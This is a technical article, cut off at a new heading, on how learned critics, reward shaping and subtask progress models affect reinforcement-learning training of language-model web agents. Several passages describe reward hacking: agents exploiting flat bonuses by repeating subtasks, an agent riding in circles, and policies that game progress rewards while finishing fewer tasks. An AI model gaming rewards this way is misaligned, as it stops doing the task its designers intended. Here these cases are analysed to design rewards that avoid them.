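# Value functions for rewarding subtasks in long-horizon language model training: when learned critics help and when they mislead

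## What does a value function do when a language model is trained?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. A program or a second model scores each attempt, and a training step makes the choices that led to a good score more likely and those that led to a bad score less likely. A value function estimates, at any point in an attempt, the reward still to come. It matters most when the task is long and the score arrives only at the end, because that score is then the only feedback on hundreds or thousands of choices. Working out which choices produced the score is called credit assignment. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, recommend value functions for this problem because they make it possible to judge an action before the delayed reward arrives.

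### One task, one reward

Suppose a language model must use a web browser to open a customer's latest invoice. It has to log in to the supplier's site, find the list of invoices and open the newest one. A script checks the final page and gives a reward of 1 if the right invoice is on it and 0 if not. The model gets no separate reward for logging in or finding the list.

In reinforcement learning, the language model is the policy, which gives each possible next action a probability. The state is the situation in which the model acts, which here consists of the instruction, the model's output so far, and whatever the browser has returned. A trajectory is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the last action. The reward given at the end is called a terminal reward. The return is the sum of all rewards along the trajectory, which here is just the terminal reward. The horizon is the number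 of decisions between the start and the final reward, and it depends on whether decisions are counted in subtasks, turns or tokens. A turn is one response from the model and the browser's reply to it, and tokens are the words and word-pieces that a language model produces one at a time. The invoice task might take three subtasks, a dozen turns and several thousand tokens.

The choice of what counts as an action also changes the mathematics. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) treats every token as an action. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each action adds one token, so the next state is fully predictable. That suits a written solution to a maths problem. For agents, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, treats a whole response as the action. The environment's reply is then partly random, and the model sees only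 part of the environment's state. The survey puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one software-engineering set-up, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

### Value and advantage

The value of a state is the return to expect from there if the current policy carries on:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\,[\text{return from } s \text{ onward}]$$

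With a terminal reward of 0 or 1, the value of a state is the probability that the model will succeed from there. This value depends on the policy as well as the state. If training makes the model better at reading tables, the value of a page that lists invoices goes up even though the page hasn't changed.

Suppose the policy has a 0.8 chance of logging in, then a 0.625 chance of finding the list, then a 0.8 chance of opening the right invoice, and that failing any step fails the task. Multiplying the chances of the remaining steps gives a value of 0.8 on the list page, 0.5 just after the log-in and 0.4 at the start.

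The advantage compares one action with the policy's usual behaviour. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return when the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as normal. Then

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

If each subtask counts as a single action, a successful log-in has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, finding the list has +0.3, and opening the right invoice has +0.2. These advantages plus the starting value of 0.4 add up to 1, the whole reward. If the model opens the wrong invoice instead, logging in and finding the list keep their +0.1 and +0.3, but the wrong click gets −0.8, which brings the total to 0. A failed attempt can therefore still reinforce the subtasks that went well, which is the main appeal of the method. Logging in gets the smallest advantage, even though the other subtasks depend on it, because the policy usually succeeds at it and the starting value already reflects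 that.

True advantages are often concentrated in a few steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success before and after each reasoning step on problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and found that most steps barely changed it. In the solution they print, the model always reaches the right answer after one decisive step.

### From advantage to a training step

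Policy gradient methods use advantages as weights. The basic formula is

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The gradient term is the direction in which to change the parameters so that this action becomes more likely. The advantage sets the size of the push and its sign: actions that beat the policy's average become more likely, and actions that fall short of it become less likely.

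Nobody knows the true advantage, so every practical method substitutes an estimate. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, simply uses the return that followed the action. This is right on average but noisy, and the noise gets worse with the horizon, since the return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of all the others. Subtracting a baseline helps. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the short proof that this does no damage on average. For any number $b(s)$ that depends on the state and not on the action,

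$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The natural choice for $b(s)$ is $V(s)$, and the return minus $V(s)$ is then an estimate of the advantage.

### The critic

A critic is a trained model that predicts value. For language models, engineers often start from a copy of the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. Training then minimises the squared difference between prediction and outcome:

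$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\big(V_\phi(s_t)-G_t\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters, $T$ for the number of steps and $G_t$ for the return from step $t$ on. With a terminal reward, every state in a successful trajectory has the target 1 and every state in a failed one has the target 0. Over many visits to similar states, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the share of 1s. That share is the value, which here is the probability of success. A state deep inside a long text may never come up twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO (described below), suggests that it may be hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token when only the last token carries a reward.

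The critic's predictions also give a quick estimate of the advantage, the one-step residual:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

This residual is the current reward plus the predicted value of the next state, minus the predicted value of the current state. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, but for language models it is usually 1. If the critic is exactly right, the residual equals the advantage on average. Using $V(s_{t+1})$ in place of the reward that actually followed is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping can also supply the critic's training target, with $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ replacing $G_t$.

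Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, is the method that Schulman and colleagues worked out in 2015 for mixing predictions with observed rewards. It adds up the present residual and all the later ones with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0, the estimate includes only the current residual, so it depends on the critic's prediction for the next state. At λ = 1 (and γ = 1), the predictions for all later states cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, leaving the observed return minus $V(s_t)$.

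The invoice task shows the trade-off. With a perfect critic, the estimate for the step that finds the list is always +0.3 at λ = 0. At λ = 1, it is +0.5 when the attempt ends well, which happens four times in five, and −0.5 when the model later opens the wrong invoice. The average is still +0.3, but the individual estimates vary widely, so λ = 0 is clearly better. With an imperfect critic, λ = 0 biases the update, whereas λ = 1 stays unbiased however bad the critic is.

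In the 2015 experiments, which trained simulated robots to walk and stand up, intermediate values of λ mostly worked best. For two-legged walking, the best λ was between 0.96 and 0.99, while λ = 0 caused too much bias and gave poor results. These values do not carry over directly to language models, because λ acts per step. At λ = 0.95, a residual 100 steps later has a weight of about 0.006. If the steps are tokens, a terminal reward several thousand tokens away therefore affects the early part of the trajectory almost entirely through the critic's predictions.

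### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms come up constantly in this field, and for present purposes they differ in where the baseline comes from.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a learned critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to take several training steps on each batch of trajectories without badly damaging the policy. The algorithm collects trajectories, computes advantages with a method such as GAE, and then updates the policy and trains the critic alongside it. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically about 20 per cent, from its value when the batch began. The critic takes considerable memory because it is usually about as large as the policy. Wang and colleagues count four models that PPO keeps in memory in the standard recipe for training on human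 preferences: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic.

Group relative policy optimization, GRPO, drops the critic. For each prompt the policy makes a group of attempts, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

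and every token in the attempt receives that same number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the memory saving as one full set of model weights.

If four of ten attempts at the invoice task succeed, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so GRPO gives every token of a success an advantage of about +1.22 and every token of a failure about −0.82. In a failed attempt, this includes the tokens for logging in correctly and finding the list before the wrong click. The group mean estimates value at the start of the task, but GRPO makes no estimate at any later state. If all ten attempts succeed or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal for improving the policy.

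Giving every token in a response the same credit is crude, but it works. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. Kazemnejad and colleagues found results like this puzzling, because finer credit should help, and they attribute them to PPO's critics being too inaccurate to provide it. However, the *DeepSeekMath* training run capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and uniform credit is a much milder simplification over a thousand tokens than over a hundred thousand.

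### Checking a critic against fresh attempts

There is a way to estimate value without any critic. Stop at a state $s$, let the current policy finish the task from there $K$ separate times, and average the returns:

$$\hat V_{MC}(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k$$

This Monte Carlo value estimate is unbiased for any $K$, even 1, so its only error is sampling noise, which shrinks slowly as $K$ grows. At a state with a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.125 with sixteen continuations and about 0.03 with 256. The procedure is practical for text because returning to an earlier state only requires feeding the partial text back into the model. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) replaces PPO's critic with these Monte Carlo estimates and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. It computes one advantage per reasoning step to limit computation.

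The same estimates can be used to test a critic. Researchers collect intermediate states, run enough continuations from each to estimate its value accurately, and compare the critic's predictions with the results. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH and found that PPO's critic was biased. A critic's training loss cannot replace this test, because the loss compares each prediction with one noisy outcome and stays well above zero even for a perfect critic.

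The true value of a state is harder to measure for a web agent. Feeding the transcript back into the model restores the text of the conversation but does not log the browser back in or undo a submitted form. Zhang therefore separates three operations that researchers may all call replay: feeding the text back in, resuming the exact internal state of the text generator, and restoring a checkpoint of the environment. Only continuations from a properly restored environment estimate the value of the state the agent was actually in. Zhang also advises repeating nominally identical branches to measure how much they differ by chance.

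### Value models, process reward models and sub-goal checkers

People often use "value model", "process reward model" and "sub-goal checker" loosely for anything that scores a trajectory partway through. A value model, or critic, predicts the final outcome under the current policy. A process reward model scores individual steps, some models for correctness and others for the step's effect on the chance of success. A sub-goal checker tests whether a condition currently holds, such as whether the browser is showing a logged-in page.

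Their outputs can conflict for the same event. The cases below start just after the agent has opened the site or logged in, and the values are again invented.

| What the agent does | Checker for "logged in" | Process reward model scoring correctness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in to the right account | passes | high | 0.40 → 0.50 |
| Logs in to an old account with no invoices | passes | low, if the model can spot the mix-up | 0.40 → near 0 |
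| After logging in, clicks the wrong menu but usually recovers | still passes | low | 0.50 → 0.48 |

Of the three, the checker is the hardest to exploit on the condition it tests, but it provides the least information about anything else. The most similar method in current use is the rule-based verifier, a program that matches a final answer or runs code against tests. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, relied on such rules in its first large reinforcement learning runs and avoided neural reward models because they feared the policy would learn to exploit them. A sub-goal checker applies the same idea partway through a task, but often nobody can write the condition down. Of the 42 papers that Zhang coded in full, 32 proposed mechanisms to address weak verification of intermediate steps.

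The distinction between process reward models and value models is less clear. Several groups have generated training labels for process reward models by running Monte Carlo continuations from each step. A model trained on such labels predicts value, or something very close to it, under the policy that produced the continuations. The two still differ in how they are used in training. *DeepSeekMath* uses the step scores as rewards in its process-supervised version of GRPO. After normalisation, each token's advantage is the sum of the scores of the steps that end at or after it, so the policy is trained to maximise those scores. A critic in PPO only helps to estimate advantages for a reward that comes from elsewhere.

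### Three uses of a value estimate

Training can use a critic's output as a baseline, a bootstrapped target or a reward, and the same error does different harm in each case.

When the value estimate serves as a baseline, the algorithm subtracts it from the observed return. If the agent finishes the invoice task and the script returns a reward of 1, the update for the log-in uses 1 minus the value predicted at the start. GAE at λ = 1 uses the critic only as a baseline.

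The value estimate replaces a return when it is used as a bootstrapped target. The update for the log-in then uses the predicted value of the logged-in page instead of the attempt's outcome. This happens in GAE whenever λ is below 1, and also when the critic trains on its own later predictions.

A value estimate becomes a reward when the designer rewards the policy for raising it, for example by giving 0.3 for moving from a page with a predicted value of 0.5 to one with 0.8. This reward can be calculated in exactly the same way as the one-step residual, $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. Schulman and colleagues noted in 2015 that the same expression gives the reward under potential-based shaping, which adds the change in some score of the state to the original reward. When the residual is used as an advantage estimate, it directly weights the update for one action, whereas a reward is first added to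 the return, so a reward for reaching the invoice list also counts towards the credit of every earlier action.

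## When do subtask rewards and value errors change what the policy learns?

Rewarding a policy for progress makes training maximise something other than the success rate, so the policy that earns the most reward may not finish the most tasks. A theorem from 1999 gives a form of progress reward that avoids this problem, but only under conditions that ordinary training code for language models can easily break.

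### Bonuses that pay more than once

The simplest subtask reward is a flat bonus, such as 0.2 every time the browser shows a logged-in page. In the invoice task, the policy could log in and out repeatedly, and five log-ins would earn as much reward as opening the right invoice. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

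In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

Giving each bonus at most once per attempt stops the policy from repeating a subtask to collect its bonus again. The bonuses can still do harm, because attempts that end at different stages receive different totals.

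### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed charging the agent for losing progress as well as paying it for gaining progress. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. This could be the fraction of subtasks done, a rough distance to the goal or a critic's prediction. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

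$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

With γ = 1 and a potential of 1/3 for the logged-in page, logging in gives a reward of +1/3 and logging out gives −1/3, so the total reward for logging in and back out is zero.

Over a whole trajectory of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every state in between drops out of the sum. For example, arriving at $s_1$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and leaving it on the next step, which is discounted by $\gamma$, subtracts the same amount. Only the terms for the starting and final states remain. $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. If the final state's term is zero, every policy loses the same amount from a given start, so the ranking of policies does not change.

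The proof that Klassen reproduces from the 1999 paper takes a different route. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, $Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')]$. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

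This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and its solution is $Q^*-\Phi$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, shaping doesn't change the best action. Klassen notes that the identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. For language models, this matters more than the result about optimal policies, because training may never reach an optimal policy.

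Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any additive reward without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to add a flat bonus without changing the optimal policy, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

Subtasks were part of the method from the start. In one of the paper's test problems, an agent on a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is

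$$\Phi_0(s)=-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ counts the sub-goals already done and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The formula is a crude guess at the negative of the work remaining. The 0.5 places the agent, on average, halfway to its next sub-goal.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The remaining term is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. In a task that never ends, it goes to zero as $T$ grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. A language model's attempts end, and γ is usually 1, so the term is the potential of the final state, which depends on what the policy did.

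*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If both can be reached in one step from a state with potential zero, their shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. Shaping therefore favors the ending with zero reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99.

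The numbers needn't be so extreme. Suppose policy A finishes the invoice task half the time and otherwise makes no progress. Policy B finishes 40 per cent of the time and otherwise stops at the list of invoices, with two of the three subtasks done. The designer adds α times the fraction of subtasks done at the end to the task reward. Policy A's average reward is then 0.5 + 0.5α. Policy B's is 0.4 from the task plus α(0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2/3) from progress, or 0.4 + 0.8α.

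| Weight α | Policy A | Policy B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | tie |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | B |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | B |

When α is above 1/3, training favours the policy that finishes fewer tasks, even though every progress score in the example is correct. Awarding a bonus of α/3 once for each subtask gives the same totals.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of every attempt removes the problem. With α = 1 and potentials of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for the start, the logged-in page and the list, a successful attempt receives +1/3, +1/3 and then 1 − 2/3 = +1/3, for a total of 1, the same as the task reward. An attempt that stops at the list receives +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3, for a total of 0. Policy A again scores 0.5 and policy B 0.4.

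Grześ points out that setting the shaping reward of the last step to zero, which he had suggested in earlier work, does not solve the problem. The agent then keeps whatever potential it had accumulated one step before the end. It is the potential itself that has to be zero, so that the last step takes back everything the agent has been paid. The rule covers every way in which an attempt can stop, including a step limit. A page on which the agent runs out of turns therefore counts as zero in that attempt and can keep its normal potential in others. (At γ = 1 any constant would do as well as zero, because it would shift every policy's return equally. With γ below 1, a positive constant would favour attempts that end sooner.)

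*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) presents MiRA, a method for training web agents that rewards changes in predicted progress. MiRA's published formula omits the final correction, and the paper describes the method as pragmatic shaping rather than classical shaping.

If an open list of invoices is useful to the customer, a designer may reasonably want to give partial credit for it. That credit belongs in the task reward, where the designer chooses its size deliberately.

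### When shaping can speed up learning

The guarantee has an awkward consequence. Take γ = λ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, and write $G_t$ for the original return from step $t$. The shaped return from the same step is

$$\tilde G_t=G_t-\Phi(s_t)$$

so the potential acts purely as a baseline. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this identity for language models. It treats the log-probability that a fine-tuned model gives to each token as a shaped reward, and shows that the average policy gradient is the same as under the underlying reward.

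If training uses a critic that predicts shaped returns perfectly, shaping no longer affects even the noise. The critic outputs $V(s_t)-\Phi(s_t)$, and subtracting this from the shaped return $G_t-\Phi(s_t)$ leaves $G_t-V(s_t)$, the same as without shaping. The potential $\Phi$ also cancels in the one-step residual, so with an exact critic shaping has no effect at any λ. Shaping also has no effect in GRPO with one score per attempt, because all attempts in a group start from the same state. Each total changes by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

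Shaping therefore cannot help a policy that never succeeds if the training signal is the full return. Every $G_t$ is 0 and the potential is only a baseline, so the average update is zero no matter how much progress some attempts made.

With bootstrapping, shaping can change the advantage estimates early in training. Suppose training has just begun, the critic predicts 0 everywhere and λ = 0. Without shaping, the estimate for a successful log-in is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, and only the last click of a successful attempt gets any signal. With the potentials above, logging in gets +1/3 immediately. This difference is temporary. As the critic learns to predict the shaped returns, the estimate for logging in moves towards its true advantage of +0.1, whatever the potential was.

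*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) makes this idea of a head start precise. It compares two learners that each keep a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. One receives shaping rewards. The other does not, but its table starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates, so their entries for state $s$ always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, any rule that chooses actions by comparing entries behaves identically for both learners.

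Wiewiora warns that starting values can mislead a learner. If they are too low, the learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. Optimistic starting values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, since both learners must see the same sequence of samples. Unlike in a table, changing a neural critic's prediction for one page also changes its predictions for similar pages. Training can also overwrite a starting value, whereas a shaping reward stays in the calculation for as long as the designer keeps applying it.

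The theory of exploration gives no general reason to expect shaping to speed up learning. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) studies learners that usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one. If the potential is zero at the start and end of an attempt, shaping leaves every policy's total return unchanged, so the paper's measure of how hard exploration is doesn't change either. The paper notes that this seems surprising given how well shaping has worked in practice.

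Schulman and colleagues show that GAE is a sum of shaped rewards, with the critic's prediction as the potential, discounted by γλ instead of γ. If the critic is exact, the later shaped rewards average zero whatever the agent does now, so the extra discount reduces only noise. If the critic is wrong, the later rewards also help correct its errors, and the extra discount weakens that correction.

Shaping can add noise to the gradient if the code includes the shaping rewards in the return but trains the critic only on whether the task succeeded. The update then subtracts both $\Phi$ and $V$. On the list page, where the value is 0.8 and the potential is 2/3, the combined baseline is about 1.47, so even a success gets a negative weight of −0.47. The average gradient is still correct, but the mean squared weight rises from 0.16 to 0.60. Training the critic on the shaped returns avoids this.

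### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, but a learned potential changes whenever its model trains. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, identified that assumption as a limitation of the existing proofs and extended the guarantee to potentials that vary over time. The shaping reward becomes

$$F_t=\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\Phi_t(s_t)$$

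where the subscript gives the time at which the agent was in the state. The sum still cancels because the number added on arrival at a state is the number subtracted on departure. The potential doesn't have to settle down first.

The cancellation fails if the code scores the same visit twice with different versions of the model. Suppose the logged-in page scores 1/3 when the agent arrives, the model then trains, and the page scores 1/2 when the agent leaves. The attempt loses 1/6 only because the model changed. Scoring each attempt in one pass with a frozen copy of the model prevents this. Later versions can then score later batches differently without changing which policy is best.

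### Progress scores from a language model

A sub-goal can also change partway through an attempt, and applying the guarantee then takes more care. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) describes an agent in which one language model writes a list of sub-goals, and the same model scores from 0 to 1 how close the current state is to completing the active one. A separate policy, trained with PPO, chooses the actions. The potential is $\Phi(s,g)=c\cdot\text{score}(s,g)$, where $g$ is the active sub-goal and $c$ is a positive constant.

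The paper's central proposition is that, in tasks that never end, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s',g)-\Phi(s,g)$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The paper claims this holds for any rule for switching sub-goals, and however wrong the scores are at individual states. It contrasts this with Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model writes general reward code and a bad reward can change the optimum. The paper does not claim that its shaping speeds up learning, and it says that a poor potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

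For a single fixed sub-goal, the result follows from the 1999 proof. The trouble comes at a switch, because the formula uses the same $g$ for both states. When the sub-goal changes from $g$ to $g'$ on arrival at state $s'$ at step $t+1$, the agent has received credit for $\Phi(s',g)$, but the next step subtracts $\Phi(s',g')$. This leaves

$$\gamma^{t+1}\big[\Phi(s',g)-\Phi(s',g')\big]$$

in the total. A sub-goal that the agent has just completed scores close to 1, and the next one may well score close to 0, so the remainder is nearly a flat bonus of $c$.

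Policies A and B show that this can reverse the ranking even when the potential is zero at the end. With γ close to 1 and scores of exactly 1 and 0 at each switch, a successful attempt passes through two switches and earns 1 + 2c. Policy B's failed attempts also earn 2c, while policy A's earn nothing. The average rewards are 0.5 + c for A and 0.4 + 2c for B, so B ranks higher when c exceeds 0.1. The proposition therefore does not hold for every switching rule with the formula as written.

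The fix is to include the active sub-goal in the state and use $\gamma\Phi(s',g')-\Phi(s,g)$ as the shaping reward. On its own, this would penalize finishing a sub-goal, because the score falls from about 1 to about 0 when the next sub-goal becomes active. Defining the potential as the number of completed sub-goals plus the score for the current one would avoid this drop.

Hounwanou and colleagues also checked their proposition numerically on a three-state task, using γ = 0.9 and four potentials, one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward. The best policy was the same under all four. With a constant potential of 1, the best achievable return fell from 0.90 to 0.71, which equals 0.90 − 1 + 0.81. The last term is $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, so the potential was not zero at the end. This did not change the best policy because the task has only one terminal state, but for the same reason the check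 could not detect the kind of failure in Grześ's example.

The paper contains no evidence about learning speed. Its one training experiment, in a small grid world with a locked door, ran without shaping because scoring every step would have taken weeks on the available hardware. The agent with sub-goals succeeded in 9.3 per cent of attempts and plain PPO in 28.1 per cent, with three runs each and overlapping confidence intervals. The agent with sub-goals did not advance past its first sub-goal in any run, because the planner produced phrases such as "Turn left to face east again" and the completion checker was designed to match phrases such as "pick up X".

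### One wrong prediction in three uses

Shaping with a zero terminal potential tolerates wrong scores because they cancel. Some other uses of a value estimate lack this protection. The easiest way to see this is to follow a single error through each use.

In the running example, the agent logs in successfully 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the other 20 per cent of the time it logs in to an old account with no invoices and cannot recover. The true values are 0.4 at the start, 0.5 after logging in to the right account and 0 after logging in to the old one. The critic is correct everywhere except on the old account's page, where it predicts 0.6, perhaps because the page looks like any other logged-in page.

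| How training uses the prediction | Average signal for the right account | Average signal for the old account |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (λ = 1) | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Bootstrapped target (λ = 0) | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Only reward, with the final prediction kept | +0.1 | +0.2 |

**As a baseline,** the prediction for the old account's page doesn't affect the update for logging in, which subtracts the correct prediction at the start. The error affects only actions taken on the page, giving each an advantage of −0.6 instead of 0. Because all the actions in a state share the same baseline, the error adds noise but no bias to the plain policy gradient. PPO's clipping rule treats positive and negative advantages differently, so a large baseline error can also change which updates it clips.

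**As a bootstrapped target,** the wrong prediction gives the old account 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, twice the credit the right account gets, so training makes the mistake more likely. Collecting more attempts with the same critic only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because, even with unlimited data, it can stop an algorithm from converging or lead it to a solution that is not even a local optimum.

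Raising λ reduces the bias. If the attempt ends one step after the log-in, the estimate for the old account is 0.2 − 0.6λ, so the bias is 0.6(1 − λ), which is only 0.03 at λ = 0.95. Raising λ helps less when the critic repeats the same error over many steps. An error of ε that persists for $k$ steps after an action biases the action's estimate by $(1-\lambda^k)\varepsilon$. At λ = 0.95 and $k$ = 100, more than 99 per cent of the error remains. When each step is one token, 100 steps may be a single short turn.

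The bias lasts only as long as the critic's error. If the critic trains on real outcomes, each visit to the old account gives it a target of 0, so its prediction falls from 0.6 towards 0 and the signal for logging in to that account becomes negative.

**As a reward,** the same prediction can cause anything from no harm to lasting harm, depending on how the designer computes the reward from it. If the designer adds changes in predicted value to the task reward and sets the final potential to zero, an attempt that goes through the old account gets +0.2 on arrival and −0.6 at the end. The total is −0.4, the same as in the baseline case.

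The objective changes if attempts can end on the old account's page and keep its predicted value. If changes in predicted value are rewarded with weight α, the right account earns 0.5 + 0.1α on average and the old one earns 0.2α. The right account still earns more for any α below 5, because the script's reward outweighs the error. If the designer drops the script's reward and rewards only predicted value, the old account earns more, at 0.2 compared with 0.1.

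The bootstrapped target gave the same two numbers, but only as a poor estimate of an objective that still favoured the right account. Under the new reward, those numbers are the objective itself, so setting λ to 1 or using a perfect critic would only help training find the old account more reliably. The error goes away if the designer keeps training the scoring model on real outcomes, but a frozen scoring model will keep giving a reward of 0.6 for a page from which the agent cannot succeed.

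## How does a learned progress model turn finished subtasks into reward?

A progress model predicts how much of a task is complete, and training rewards the policy when the prediction rises. In MiRA, Google DeepMind's web-agent method, one language model writes the sub-goals and checks when each is done. A second model learns from those checks to predict progress, and changes in its prediction are added to the reward. MiRA beat other ways of training the same agent, but the test was small. Its reward also does not meet the conditions under which shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

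### Writing and checking the sub-goals

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, receives the task and a screenshot of the first page and splits the task into exactly four sub-goals. For example, it split a request to report an invoice's grand total into going to the invoices section, searching for the invoice number, opening the invoice's details, and identifying the total. The same model later reads each attempt and records, step by step, which sub-goals are done. A separate judge model decides whether the whole attempt succeeded.

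Wang and colleagues compared these records with the final outcomes of the attempts. Of the attempts that completed every sub-goal, 79 per cent succeeded. However, only 60 per cent of the successful attempts completed every sub-goal, because the agent sometimes found a route that skipped one. The fraction of sub-goals completed predicted success better. Its AUROC was 0.84, which means that a randomly chosen success had a higher fraction than a randomly chosen failure about 84 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

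That result is about whole attempts. For a progress reward to work, the score must also rise at the steps that helped, and comparing final totals with outcomes cannot test this. The figures may also look slightly better than they should, since Wang and colleagues used the same validation process to revise the prompt until it worked best.

### From checks to progress labels

The checks jump from one sub-goal to the next, so MiRA fills in the steps between them. If sub-goal $j$ of $K$ is complete at step $t_j$ and the next one at step $t_{j+1}$, a step $t$ between the two has the label

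$$p^*_t=\frac{1}{K}\left(j+\frac{t-t_j}{t_{j+1}-t_j}\right)$$

The last stretch ends at the final step of the attempt, not at the step where the last check passes, so the label keeps rising while the agent verifies its work and exits.

The paper's example has three sub-goals. The agent completes two of them at steps 2 and 4, passes the third check at step 6 and exits at step 9.

| Step | What has happened | Label |
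|---|---|---|
| 2 | first sub-goal done | 0.33 |
| 3 | halfway to the second | 0.50 |
| 4 | second sub-goal done | 0.67 |
| 6 | third check passes | 0.80 |
| 7 | agent is finishing up | 0.87 |
| 9 | agent exits | 1.00 |

The label at step 7 is (2 + 3/5)/3, which the paper gives as about 0.86 because it rounds the thirds first.

These labels measure the share of time elapsed between one sub-goal and the next, so a pointless scroll raises the label as much as a useful click. Each sub-goal also counts equally, whether it is easy or hard. In the earlier invoice task, logging in would account for a third of the progress, although its true advantage was only 0.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions should account for difficulty.

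### Two critics and one training signal

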